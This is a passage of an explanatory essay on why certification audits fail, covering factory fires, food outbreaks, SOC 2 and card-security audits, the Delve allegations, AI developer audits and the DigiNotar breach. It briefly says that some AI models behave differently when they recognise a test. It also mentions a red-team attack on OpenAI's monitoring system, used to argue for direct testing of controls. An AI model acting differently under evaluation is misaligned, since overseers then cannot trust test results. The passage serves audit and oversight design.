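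The number of deaths is still uncertain. SAI at first said nearly 300, and an early estimate was 289. The first inquiry report counted 259, while court records confirmed 262. Saage-Maaß's *Legal interventions and transnational alliances in the Ali Enterprises case* (2022) gives at least 258. Families told The New York Times that another 48 people were missing. Many bodies had burned beyond recognition, so investigators needed DNA tests to identify them. Most workers also had no formal contract to show they had been in the building.

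Only 268 of the factory's workers were registered with the provincial social security institution. Before the fire, an auditor could have compared that number with the size of the workforce. Records from a public body that the owners did not control would then have shown that the factory's paperwork was unreliable, though they would not have revealed a locked door.

### False pass or lapse?

RINA (2018) said that the factory complied with SA8000 at the time of the audit, and that photographs taken after the fire appeared to show substantially different conditions from those about two months earlier. On this account, the auditor was right to certify the factory, which then failed to maintain the standard.

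The accreditor's inquiry reached a different conclusion. According to Saage-Maaß, SAI reported in 2013 that the certification process had involved serious shortcomings and "even fraudulent behaviour". Klampfl (2026), in *Criticism of social audits*, lists some of the errors. The audit report falsely stated that the factory had fire extinguishers and fire buckets, kept its exits unlocked and held regular fire drills.

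Neither side is neutral. SAI's reputation was at stake, and blame on RINA and its subcontractor would hurt SAI less than blame on SA8000 as a whole. Saage-Maaß works for ECCHR, which helped survivors and families bring claims. RINA has refused to release the audit report, citing legal reasons, so outsiders cannot compare it with the building.

Shaikh's account is the strongest evidence against RINA's explanation, because he worked for a possible buyer and had no stake in SA8000. He reported a locked exit in the month RI&CA finished its audit and in the two previous years. The owners would have had to unlock it for the auditors but keep it locked when Shaikh visited. That is possible, since another worker described managers putting up first-aid boxes before inspections and putting them away afterwards. But it would mean that the auditors were fooled by a staged visit, not that a safe factory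 later became dangerous. Even a short visit should also have revealed that there was no fire alarm.

According to Clean Clothes Campaign, RINA claimed in a March 2013 letter that photographs proved the factory had emergency exits. Photographs of exits do not show whether workers can open them on a normal workday.

### What happened in court

Police charged the owners, Arshad and Shahid Bhaila, soon after the fire. Their lawyer used the certificate, which was meant to protect workers, in the owners' defence, arguing that Ali Enterprises was a "state-of-the-art factory that met international standards".

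Police investigators said in 2012 that they had ruled out sabotage, but the case later became an arson prosecution. On 22 September 2020 an anti-terrorism court in Karachi sentenced two former workers of the Muttahida Qaumi Movement, a political party, to death and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life imprisonment. The owners received no sentence, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. In September 2023 the Sindh High Court upheld the two death sentences and acquitted the gatekeepers.

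Even if the verdict of arson is right, people died because they could not get out. A relative of the owners had argued that safety schemes are not designed to cope with sabotage. That is true of preventing arson, but fire exits are meant for fires of any cause.

Survivors and relatives also filed criminal complaints in Italy to hold RINA to account, but the public prosecutor in Genoa closed the investigation in early 2016. According to ECCHR's *After factory fire in Pakistan proceedings against auditor in Italy*, the prosecutor concluded that there had been no crime because the audit was voluntary.

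In September 2018 seven organisations complained about RINA to Italy's National Contact Point, the counterpart of the German office that handled the Rana Plaza complaint. According to the OECD, RINA replied that it had followed the accreditation rules. Mediation produced a draft settlement under which RINA would pay $400,000, or roughly $1,500 for each death, and revise its certification system. The complainants signed it in March 2020, but RINA refused to sign that autumn. In its final statement, the Italy National Contact Point (2020) could only recommend that RINA make a humanitarian gesture "without any implication in terms of liability". RINA (2021) then said it would arrange scholarships for schoolchildren in Pakistan, but that it rejected any liability and would not apologise.

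KiK had issued no certificate, but it paid far more than the certification body. In 2016, after a long public campaign and while facing a lawsuit in Germany, it agreed to pay $5.15 million towards compensation, on top of earlier emergency relief. Campaigners could pressure a retailer with shops and customers in ways they could not pressure a certification body that few shoppers had heard of.

### Peanuts nobody tested

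The Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) made peanut butter and peanut paste in Blakely, Georgia, for Kellogg and other food companies. In a report dated 27 March 2008, an auditor from AIB International rated the plant "superior". Moss and Martin (2009) described his visit in the New York Times investigation *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors*. PCA paid for the audit and knew when he was coming. He had less than a day to inspect a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella, and the audit did not require him to test for it.

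Within months people began to fall ill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded 714 cases of salmonella poisoning in 46 states and said the infection might have contributed to nine deaths. The true number of illnesses was higher, because most people with food poisoning never have a laboratory test.

A subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce investigated the outbreak and held hearings in February and March 2009. The evidence showed that PCA's own tests had found salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008 and that the company had shipped products anyway, sometimes after a second test came back negative. Kellogg's chief executive told the subcommittee that his company had relied on AIB's audits. In 2015 a federal court sentenced PCA's president, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

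Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the Blakely plant in 2002 and to PCA's Texas plant in 2006, and both times it decided not to buy from the company. The comparison with AIB is imperfect, because one visit was six years earlier and the other was to a different plant. But Nestlé's auditors worked for a company that would use the peanuts in its own products, and they examined the important question of whether PCA had a plan for monitoring dangerous bacteria.

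### Melons with a score of 96%

Jensen Farms grew and packed cantaloupes in Colorado. Its audit company, Primus Labs, subcontracted the work to a smaller firm, Bio Food Safety. On 25 July 2011, a date Jensen Farms had known in advance, that firm's auditor spent about four hours at the packing plant. He gave the plant a score of 96% and a "superior" rating.

The first known victim of the listeria outbreak fell ill six days later. The CDC counted 147 cases in 28 states and 33 deaths, making the outbreak one of the deadliest foodborne outbreaks in US history. In September, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 39 swabs from surfaces in the plant and found listeria on 13 of them.

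The House committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe at Jensen Farms* (January 2012) traces the outbreak partly to an audit in 2010. An auditor from the same firm had warned the farm that the recirculated water it used to cool melons could spread contamination. The farm then replaced its cooling equipment with a second-hand machine built to wash potatoes, which used fresh water but no disinfectant and was hard to clean. The 2011 auditor noted on the front page of his report that the wash water contained no antimicrobial solution.

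The FDA recommended disinfecting wash water but did not require it, and the auditor took no samples of the melons or the machinery. The farm could therefore skip disinfection and still do well on the checklist, so the audit may have been a missed harm rather than a false pass. A test on 25 July might not have found anything. Listeria can take weeks to make someone ill, so the first patients may have eaten melons packed either before the audit or soon after it. But an auditor who considered the missing disinfectant and the uncleanable machine together would have had good reason to order a test.

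### What 17,000 audits recorded

These cases became famous because people died, so they can't show how auditors usually perform. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories in 66 countries. They asked what sort of audit recorded fewer violations, and found that the number was lower when

- an auditor on the team had audited the same factory before,
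- the team had less experience or less training,
- every member of the team was a man, or
- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

The finding on payment fits the evidence from Gujarat. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers or stopped noticing familiar faults. Women auditors may notice different problems from men, or women workers may tell them more, which would matter in an industry where most workers are women and sexual harassment is common.

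The study counts what auditors wrote down, which depends on three things:

recorded violations = actual violations × share noticed × share reported

A report that lists six violations could come from a careful audit of a factory with six, or from an audit of a factory with 12 that missed three and left another three out of the report. The researchers used statistical controls to compare similar factories, but no one went back to count the violations independently, whereas the backchecks in Gujarat did remeasure pollution. The researchers therefore could not calculate how many violations any team missed or rule out that some teams recorded too many.

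The way companies assign auditors could also explain some of the pattern. If they send women mainly to factories with mostly female workers, and conditions there are worse, mixed teams will record more violations even if they are no better at finding them. A returning auditor may also find fewer violations because the factory has fixed its faults since the last visit. Still, it is unlikely that all four differences came entirely from the factories. Mixed teams, proper training and a new auditor for each visit are cheap precautions that a scheme could adopt before the question is settled.

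### Arriving without warning

Unannounced visits are the obvious answer to staged ones. BSCI, whose code the auditors used at Rana Plaza, has added them to its system. The Fair Wear Foundation, which monitors factories for clothing brands, kept to announced visits because it values a good relationship with the factory, according to Terwindt and Saage-Maass. Announced visits are reasonable for helping a willing factory improve, but much less suitable for deciding whether a factory deserves a certificate.

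The best direct test of surprise visits comes from hospitals. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced accreditation visits. They expected the unannounced visits to reveal more breaches of the standards, but found no significant difference. The sample was small, and a hospital with poor record-keeping has less to hide than a factory with a locked fire exit. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that surprise visits alone will solve the problem.

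An unannounced inspection also stops being a surprise once the inspectors arrive. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied patients at 1,984 hospitals. Among patients admitted during the week of a surprise inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff took more care while inspectors were in the building. (Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test.) An unannounced factory auditor therefore needs to see the fire exits within minutes of arriving, before the opening meeting with the managers. The scheme must also count a long wait at the gate as a failed audit, or managers can gain time by keeping the auditor outside.

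### Talking to workers elsewhere

Workers can speak more freely away from the factory. Survivors of the Ali Enterprises fire said managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors about their working conditions. If half of all workers would speak honestly in private, five interviews would give a 97% chance of reaching at least one of them, compared with 64% from 20 interviews in the earlier example. During Shaikh's visit, even basic interviews with workers exposed training records that would have passed a document review.

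The Fair Wear Foundation interviews workers off site before its auditors enter a factory. Terwindt and Saage-Maass cite research by Fütterer, which found that the foundation's audit reports seemed to reflect factory conditions reliably but that the system did not improve those conditions on its own. Audit findings help workers only if a buyer or a scheme owner acts on them.

Protecting workers who report abuses can also make it harder to act on their reports. In 2025 the campaign groups Swedwatch and AwazCDS reported labour abuses in Pakistan's home-textile industry without naming the factories. In *SAI disclosure re- use of certification scheme at factory* (2025), Social Accountability International accepted their reasons for secrecy but said it could not check whether any of the factories held an SA8000 certificate. A scheme could reduce this problem by having its own interviewers collect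 workers' accounts and then sending an auditor to check the doors or the payroll, so that nothing in the audit report points to a particular worker.

### Testing the product

For food, the most direct remedy is to take samples, but a few samples of a lightly contaminated product will usually miss the problem. If a share *p* of the portions in a batch is contaminated and the auditor tests *n* portions at random, the chance of finding at least one contaminated portion is

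1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Share contaminated | 1 sample | 10 samples | 60 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% | Almost 100% |

This is also why PCA's second tests provided no reassurance. If 1% of a batch is contaminated, a single new sample will test negative 99 times out of 100. A positive result shows that the batch contains salmonella, even if a later test is negative.

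Swabbing the equipment can work better, because bacteria that settle in a machine spread over its surfaces. At Jensen Farms, a third of the FDA's swabs were positive. At that rate, five swabs would have had an 87% chance of finding listeria (1 − (2/3)<sup>5</sup>), although contamination may have been lower in July. A few laboratory tests would have added little to the cost of the audit, but a positive result could have forced the farm to stop selling melons at the height of the season. A firm that commissions its own audit therefore has a reason not to ask for tests.

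### Keeping evidence of the visit

Social Accountability International (SAI) now asks auditors for more proof of what they saw. The audit form in its *Interim Minimum Audit Report* (2026) has a log of photographs, in which auditors describe each picture and link it to a finding, and a page for the whole team, including interpreters, to sign. The log would make it harder to certify a factory that nobody had visited, but RINA's photographs of emergency exits suggest that it would be less effective against staging. A short video of an auditor opening each exit from the inside during a normal shift would be better evidence.

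Shaikh had found the locked exit at Ali Enterprises three times before the 2012 fire, but his reports were for a single client. Scott Nova of the Worker Rights Consortium, a monitoring group, argued after the fire that inspectors who find such a danger have a moral duty to make sure others know. Avedis Seferian, who ran another certification programme, replied that a public blacklist might drive away customers and put workers out of their jobs. His objection is serious for a fault like unpaid overtime, which a factory may need time to correct, but weak for a locked fire exit, which a manager can open the same day. A scheme could require auditors to notify the accreditor and every known buyer within 24 hours of finding an immediate danger to life, and keep the rest of the report confidential.

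### How much a short visit can promise

Auditors object that critics expect too much of them. They argue that a few days' work cannot guarantee a factory's condition months later. Klampfl adds that even an imperfect audit has some chance of finding abuses, and that the prospect of an audit gives factories a reason to follow the standard.

The objection is fair when conditions do change after the visit, but it does not excuse an auditor who missed an existing problem, such as the lack of a fire alarm. It also conflicts with how certification bodies sell their services. An SA8000 certificate is valid for three years, and buyers treat it as a statement about the factory in general, not just its condition during the audit.

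A certificate based on a short visit should claim only what that visit can support. It could state how many hours the auditors spent on site, whether the managers knew they were coming, who chose the workers for interview and which tests the auditors did not carry out. Kellogg might have read AIB's "superior" rating differently if the certificate had also stated that the auditor spent less than a day at the plant and did not test for salmonella.

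## Checking security from records

A factory auditor can push on a fire exit to see whether it opens, but an auditor of a software company's security has much less to look at, because the protections are mostly settings, permissions and habits, such as who can read the customer database and whether anyone responds to alerts. The auditor learns about these largely from policies, screenshots, logs and signed forms, nearly all of which the company supplies. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2026) warns that compliance can look complete on paper while significant risks remain.

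### What a SOC 2 report contains

Large US companies often ask software suppliers for a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report. A control is any measure meant to prevent or detect a problem, such as a rule that managers must approve new accounts. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the framework, and only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign a report.

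In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on one company's controls, with the same level of assurance as an audit of its accounts. Amy Pawlicki, a vice-president of the AICPA, stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) that SOC 2 is not a certification. Many buyers treat it as one anyway.

A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. A rule that departing employees lose their accounts within a day could pass a type 1 examination as soon as the company adopts it. For type 2, the auditor should take a sample of employees who left and check when their accounts closed.

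The company chooses which of five categories the report covers: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. It also describes its own system and lists the controls, but the auditor must design the tests and write up the results. Two companies with clean reports may therefore have promised very different things.

### How the card industry checks security

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) gives companies less choice, because businesses that handle card data accept it through their contracts. Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the council that maintains it. The standard's 12 main requirements cover matters such as encryption, passwords and access to card data.

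The largest merchants usually hire an approved assessor every year. The assessor reads documents, interviews staff, examines a sample of systems and writes a report on compliance. Small merchants mostly assess themselves with a questionnaire. The standard also requires regular scans for known weaknesses and, for many companies, a penetration test, in which experts try to break in. These tests give evidence that a policy document can't provide, but they cover only the systems in scope, meaning those that handle card data or connect to systems that do.

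Heartland Payment Systems, a US company that processed card payments for shops and restaurants, passed its assessment in April 2008, when attackers were already inside its corporate network. They had entered around the end of 2007 through a flaw in a web form, and took about six months to reach the separate payment network. Julia Cheney of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia later wrote that internal and external audits had missed the flaw for years. Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009. Prosecutors charged a hacker, Albert Gonzalez, with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and several other companies.

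The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, according to its chief executive. Two months later, thieves entered its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They installed software on its cash registers that copied the details of about 40 million cards. Target's security software had raised alarms, but the company did not act on them in time.

### Can a compliant company be breached?

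In March 2009 Ellen Richey, Visa's head of risk, said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies and put it back later that spring, after a new assessment.

If Richey was right, every breached company that had been assessed either should not have passed or had since fallen out of compliance, and no breach was due to a gap in the standard itself. A lapse after the assessment is plausible in a network that changes every day, but it is harder to accept at Target, where the theft came only about two months later. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2015 that consultants whom Target hired just after the breach had found nothing to stop them moving through its network to the cash registers. Such a basic weakness had probably existed when Target was assessed in September.

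Visa's claim is testable in principle, because an investigator could find a breached company that met every requirement. If true, it could be strong evidence for the standard. Verizon, which assesses companies and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that fewer than three in ten companies were still fully compliant when it checked them within a year of passing. If 29% of companies were compliant at any time and compliance gave no protection, about six of every twenty breached companies would be compliant, and the chance of finding none among twenty would be about 0.1% (0.71<sup>20</sup>).

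That reasoning depends on investigators judging breached companies as they would any other, but they know there was a breach, start from the hole the attackers used, and keep looking for weeks. The standard has more than 200 detailed requirements. If an investigator had a 1% chance of finding some fault under each, a company that had passed honestly would still fail 87% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>). The card companies also have a financial interest in investigators finding a fault, since their rules let them recover fraud losses from breached companies that broke the standard.

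In a fair test, the same investigators would examine breached and unbreached companies without knowing which were which. Without such a comparison, no number of breaches can disprove the claim. The claim is also of little use to customers, who need to know whether a company is compliant before a breach happens.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software that it said would get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days. On 19 March 2026, an anonymous writer who said they worked for a former client alleged that Delve wrote its clients' audit reports itself and that audit firms signed them without checking (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

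The evidence came from a spreadsheet of links to hundreds of draft reports, which Delve accidentally left public in 2025. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them and found the same odd sentences in 493.

That figure became the best known, but the auditor's part of the reports is more damaging and harder to explain. The sentences behind the figure came from the part where a company describes its own systems, and a software supplier may reasonably offer a template for that. In the auditor's part, all 259 type 2 reports contained the same tests and results, including a sentence with a missing word. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the client had described its systems. In an apparent trial run, someone had typed "g" as the company's name, and the software had still produced an auditor's report.

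All 259 reports also said that the auditor could not test four controls because nothing had triggered them. According to the reports, no client had reported a security incident, made a significant change to key staff or lost a customer. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping its key staff unchanged during the audit period, the chance of all 259 doing so would be less than one in 500,000. A single report would not have looked strange to a customer, since many small companies go three months without such a change.

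According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's recent clients used one of two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for the security standard ISO 27001. DeepDelver argues that the two firms are a single operation run from India, and that their US addresses are mostly virtual offices and mailboxes. An audit firm's location is weak evidence about the quality of its work. Two other claims are more relevant: that Accorp's licence number was already in the drafts, and that a Gradient director offered both audits for less than $2,000.

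An auditor in this position depends on the software company as well as the client. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns that auditors' independence is at risk when one software company refers many of their clients, sets the audit deadlines or bundles the audit fee with its own. If that company dislikes an honest report, the auditor can lose hundreds of fees rather than the single fee lost when a client is unhappy.

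### Delve's reply and what is established

Delve denied the accusations. According to The American Bazaar, it said that it does not issue reports, that clients can choose their own auditor and that its templates are not "pre-filled evidence". Delve also said it had never signed an audit report, according to Infinity Compliance. That does not answer the accusation that Delve wrote the reports and others signed them.

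On 3 April Delve's founders called the posts a "targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. But they promised to remove substandard audit firms from their network and to offer free re-audits, and the chief executive said the company "grew too fast and fell short", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. By then Delve had parted ways with its early backer, Y Combinator. Clients including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*.

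| Claim | How well established |
|---|---|
| Delve exposed draft audit reports | Its chief executive admitted this in an email to clients, which DeepDelver reproduces |
| The drafts share text and conclusions | DeepDelver published the files, so others can repeat the count |
| Auditors signed the drafts unchanged | DeepDelver shows matching drafts and final reports for a few clients and says the rest match too |
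| Auditors did no testing of their own | An inference from the identical results, which Delve disputes |
| Delve invented evidence for some of a client's employees | The word of one anonymous client |

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* links Delve to a class action filed in California on 1 April over a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers. But that complaint accuses Mercor of poor security, which is a different question from who wrote its audit report.

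The AICPA has acted on the wider problem but has not ruled on Delve. In April it published guidance on auditors' dealings with software suppliers (*Ethics Staff Insights*, 2026). In May it told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where they see signs of trouble, they may now compare about five. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that identical risk assessments and tests can lead reviewers to judge the work below professional standards. If the leaked Delve drafts are representative, comparing five reports would have been more than enough to reveal the duplication.

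### Warning signs for readers

Accountants had described the pattern before the scandal. In February 2026, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy (*Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, 2026) that any five reports from some high-volume firms were the same apart from the client's logo. Software suppliers replied that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. That is a real benefit, and most of the signs below can have an innocent explanation.

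| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The report leaves out the product or category that matters to the reader | Another report covers it | Which report, and may I see it? |
| The wording matches other companies' reports, or the tests don't fit the business | The background text comes from a template | What did the auditor test only at this company? |
| The auditor found no exceptions, or could not test several controls | The company is small and little happened | How many staff and customers left during the period? |
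| The audit was very quick or cheap | Software collected the evidence | How many hours did the auditor work, and how many reports does the firm sign each year? |
| The results rest mainly on what staff said | Some controls leave few records | What else did the auditor examine? |
| The audit period ended long ago | The next report is due soon | What has changed since then? |

Some of these signs are visible in a single report. DeepDelver says that one client, Duos Edge, claimed an audit of all five categories, although the tests in its report covered only security. A low price can be just as revealing. DeepDelver's employer paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, which would be $30 an hour for the test even if the two audits were free. The employer says it got an automated scan instead.

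Identical wording is much harder to spot, because companies share SOC 2 reports only with selected readers. A large buyer that collects reports from hundreds of suppliers could compare them by computer. A small buyer can't, but it can check the audit firm's latest peer review. Firms in the AICPA's programme have one only every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and New York's accounting regulator, NYSED (2026), says the published results are sometimes late or wrong.

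The simplest check is to ask for the evidence behind a few controls. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to pick five to ten of their own controls at random and confirm that current evidence exists. Customers can do the same with a supplier. If a fifth of the listed controls were fictional, eight random checks would have an 83% chance of finding at least one. DeepDelver's employer ran into trouble when customers asked for its penetration test report, because it had none. Other customers never opened its SOC 2 report.

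### Records of AI safety work

An auditor would have to check many of an AI developer's safety promises from records, because by the time of the audit the developer has already tested the model, approved its release and responded to alerts, or failed to do so. Audits against ISO/IEC 42001 also rely heavily on documents.

Records can be good evidence if they are a by-product of the work. A policy requiring two people to approve any access to a model's weights proves only that someone wrote the policy. A log of every access is much stronger evidence, provided that the people being audited cannot edit it. The auditor should take such logs directly from the system and choose which dates to check, because a developer that selects its own screenshots can leave out days when the rule was broken.

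A second record can expose a false one, as social security records could have done at Ali Enterprises. Testing a large model for dangerous abilities takes a lot of computing time, so the developer's computing logs should show when it ran the tests. If a report describes a week of testing and the logs show an hour, the auditor can find the problem without understanding the tests.

Auditors can also test some controls directly. An auditor could place a harmless file beside the model weights and see whether an unauthorised account can copy it without anyone noticing. METR and Redwood Research ran a test of this kind when they attacked OpenAI's monitoring system, and they found weaknesses that a review of policies would probably have missed.

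An audit of how a developer protects its model weights should also cover the systems that connect to them, because the attackers at both Heartland and Target entered through systems away from the card data.

A scheme for AI developers should also decide, before any accident, how it will judge whether a developer was compliant when the accident happened. It could require the auditor to keep a sealed copy of the records it saw, so that investigators can tell whether the auditor wrongly passed the developer or the developer stopped complying after the audit. It could also send investigators to developers that have had no accident and publish how many fail. Frontier AI developers are few enough that the scheme could examine all of them.

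## Monitoring after certification and withdrawing certificates

An auditor observes a company only during the audit, but the certificate may stay in force for years. Meanwhile, the company may become less careful, attackers may find new methods, or someone may discover that the original finding was wrong. A scheme therefore has to keep checking companies and withdraw certificates that are no longer justified. TRUSTe skipped many of the rechecks it had promised, and even schemes that do recheck are often slow to withdraw certificates.

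### Why scheme owners hesitate

A scheme that withdraws a certificate loses fees and royalties. The withdrawal also disrupts buyers, who have to find another supplier, and workers, who may lose their jobs, and it can lead to a lawsuit. The firm knows immediately who caused its loss of business, but people put at risk by a bad certificate usually don't know about the danger yet. Even after an accident, they may have no legal claim, as the Bangladeshi workers who sued Bureau Veritas found.

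Suppose withdrawing a certificate would cost a scheme owner $50,000 in fees and legal bills. Leaving it in place carries a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost the owner $1 million and everyone else $20 million. The owner's expected loss from leaving it in place is $20,000, so it saves money by not withdrawing the certificate, even though the total expected loss, including the owner's, is $420,000.

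Website certificates are a useful exception, because companies outside the scheme can make a certificate worthless by refusing to accept it.

### What a certificate authority does

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser encrypts what they type, but this doesn't protect them if the browser is connected to an impostor's site. A certificate authority is an organisation that checks whether an applicant controls a web address, such as google.com, and then signs a small file, called a website certificate, that links the address to the site's encryption key. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature comes from an authority on its built-in list. Browser makers choose this list on behalf of visitors, who are the relying parties.

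In general, any authority on the list can vouch for any site, so an attacker needs to break into only one. If 100 authorities each had a 0.5% chance of a break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in a year would be 39% (1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>). *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, put the number of companies selling certificates in the hundreds and said they faced little supervision beyond the browser makers' conditions. One of those conditions was an audit, so the authorities were themselves certified.

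### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the government. In November 2010 the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates met two European standards. This certification was valid for three years, with yearly surveillance audits. An intruder broke into DigiNotar less than eight months after the certification.

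The security company Fox-IT investigated. The dates below come mainly from its final report, by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters DigiNotar's web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network that holds the certificate-signing servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first fraudulent certificate |
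| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers fraudulent certificates and starts to revoke them |
| 4 August | Heavy use of a fraudulent Google certificate begins |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran reports a browser warning on a public forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes that certificate, and Mozilla announces that it will stop trusting the company |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

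DigiNotar had an automated daily check that compared the certificates it had issued with its own records, but the check had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it revealed a mismatch. By 27 July the company had revoked 332 certificates, according to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). It believed it had contained the problem. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, points out in *Operation Black Tulip*.

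The Google certificate used in Iran was missing from DigiNotar's records, so the company did not know to revoke it. Browsers could ask a DigiNotar server whether a certificate was still valid, but the server normally answered "good" for any serial number it did not recognise. DigiNotar did not change the answer for these numbers to "revoked" until 1 September. A certification scheme that publishes only a list of withdrawn certificates has the same weakness, because a forged certificate will not be on the list. A list of valid certificates would expose the forgery.

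With the fraudulent certificate, attackers could pose as Google and intercept what people sent. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This only roughly indicates how many people were affected, since several can share an address. Prins warned that the attackers might have read stored email and used it to reset passwords on other services. The victims were not DigiNotar's customers, and few had probably heard of the company, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a better one.

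### How DigiNotar passed its audit

DigiNotar kept its signing servers in a room with a hand scanner and interlocking doors. But a single login with a weak password gave access to all the servers over the network. Prins also found no antivirus protection on the servers his team examined, and outdated software on the public web servers. An auditor who inspected the room and read the procedures could still have thought the security was good.

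In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a thread Schultze (2011) started on Mozilla's mailing list about the audit, Jean-Marc Desperrier saw three possibilities: the audit criteria had gaps, DigiNotar had hidden something, or PricewaterhouseCoopers had done a bad job. Gaps alone seem unlikely to be the explanation, because the Dutch telecoms regulator found that DigiNotar had broken one of the standards on quite a few points, according to *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (Frantzen, 2011). But the regulator found this ten months after the certificate was issued, so the faults may not have existed at the time of the audit.

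The Dutch government concluded that auditing methods had to change. In a 2012 letter to parliament (*Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*), the Minister of the Interior and Kingdom Relations wrote that auditors should examine the computer systems themselves as well as the management system, and should report what they tested and what they found, because until then they had reported only departures from the standard. The government's own audit service found that officials had relied heavily on the audit reports before the break-in.

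### Removing DigiNotar

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, permanently removed DigiNotar. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains that DigiNotar had known about fraudulent certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own website. Nobody could tell how many more existed, and people were already using the fraudulent certificates. Google's Chrome also blocked all of DigiNotar's certificates, as The Register (2011) reported.

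Earlier that year another authority, Comodo, had issued fraudulent certificates after a break-in. It reported them immediately, and Mozilla kept it on the list. Some readers of Mozilla's post called this too lenient. Another replied that removing Comodo would only teach other authorities to hide their mistakes.

Removing every certificate authority that suffers a break-in would discourage authorities from reporting one. Suppose an authority's business is worth $10 million. If browsers remove it after any break-in they learn of, reporting one costs the full $10 million, while hiding it costs that much only if someone finds out. Hiding it therefore has the lower expected cost unless discovery is certain. If an authority that reports promptly pays only $1 million to repair the damage, reporting has the lower expected cost when the chance of discovery is above 10%.

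DigiNotar's removal also showed how disruptive a withdrawal can be. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar had issued for government services. It ended the exemption when the government withdrew its assurance that they were safe. DigiNotar's government certificates were not all revoked until 28 September, and the tax administration kept using some other DigiNotar certificates after 1 November, accepting a risk it considered minimal. In the letter, the minister advises organisations to keep a spare certificate from another supplier.

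### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar's secrecy worked for weeks because only the company could see what it had issued. In 2013 engineers at Google published the design for a system of public logs, Certificate Transparency, which works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within a day.
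3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks them. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018.
5. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that the owners did not request.

The system also has to stop a log's operator from quietly deleting an entry. It does this with a hash function, *H*, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the fingerprints of four certificates, the operator signs and publishes

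root = *H*(*H*(*a*, *b*), *H*(*c*, *d*))

Changing or deleting any certificate changes the root, so anyone who has kept an earlier root can detect the change. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator needs to supply only *d* and *H*(*a*, *b*). In a log of a billion certificates, the proof takes about 30 fingerprints.

If browsers had required certificates to be publicly logged in 2011, the intruder would have had to publish the fraudulent Google certificates or have browsers reject them. Google could have found them within a day or two, instead of learning of the attack seven weeks after the first one was issued. But the logs do not prevent false certificates, and they help only if someone checks them, so a small charity that never searches for its own name gets little protection.

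### Symantec and Entrust

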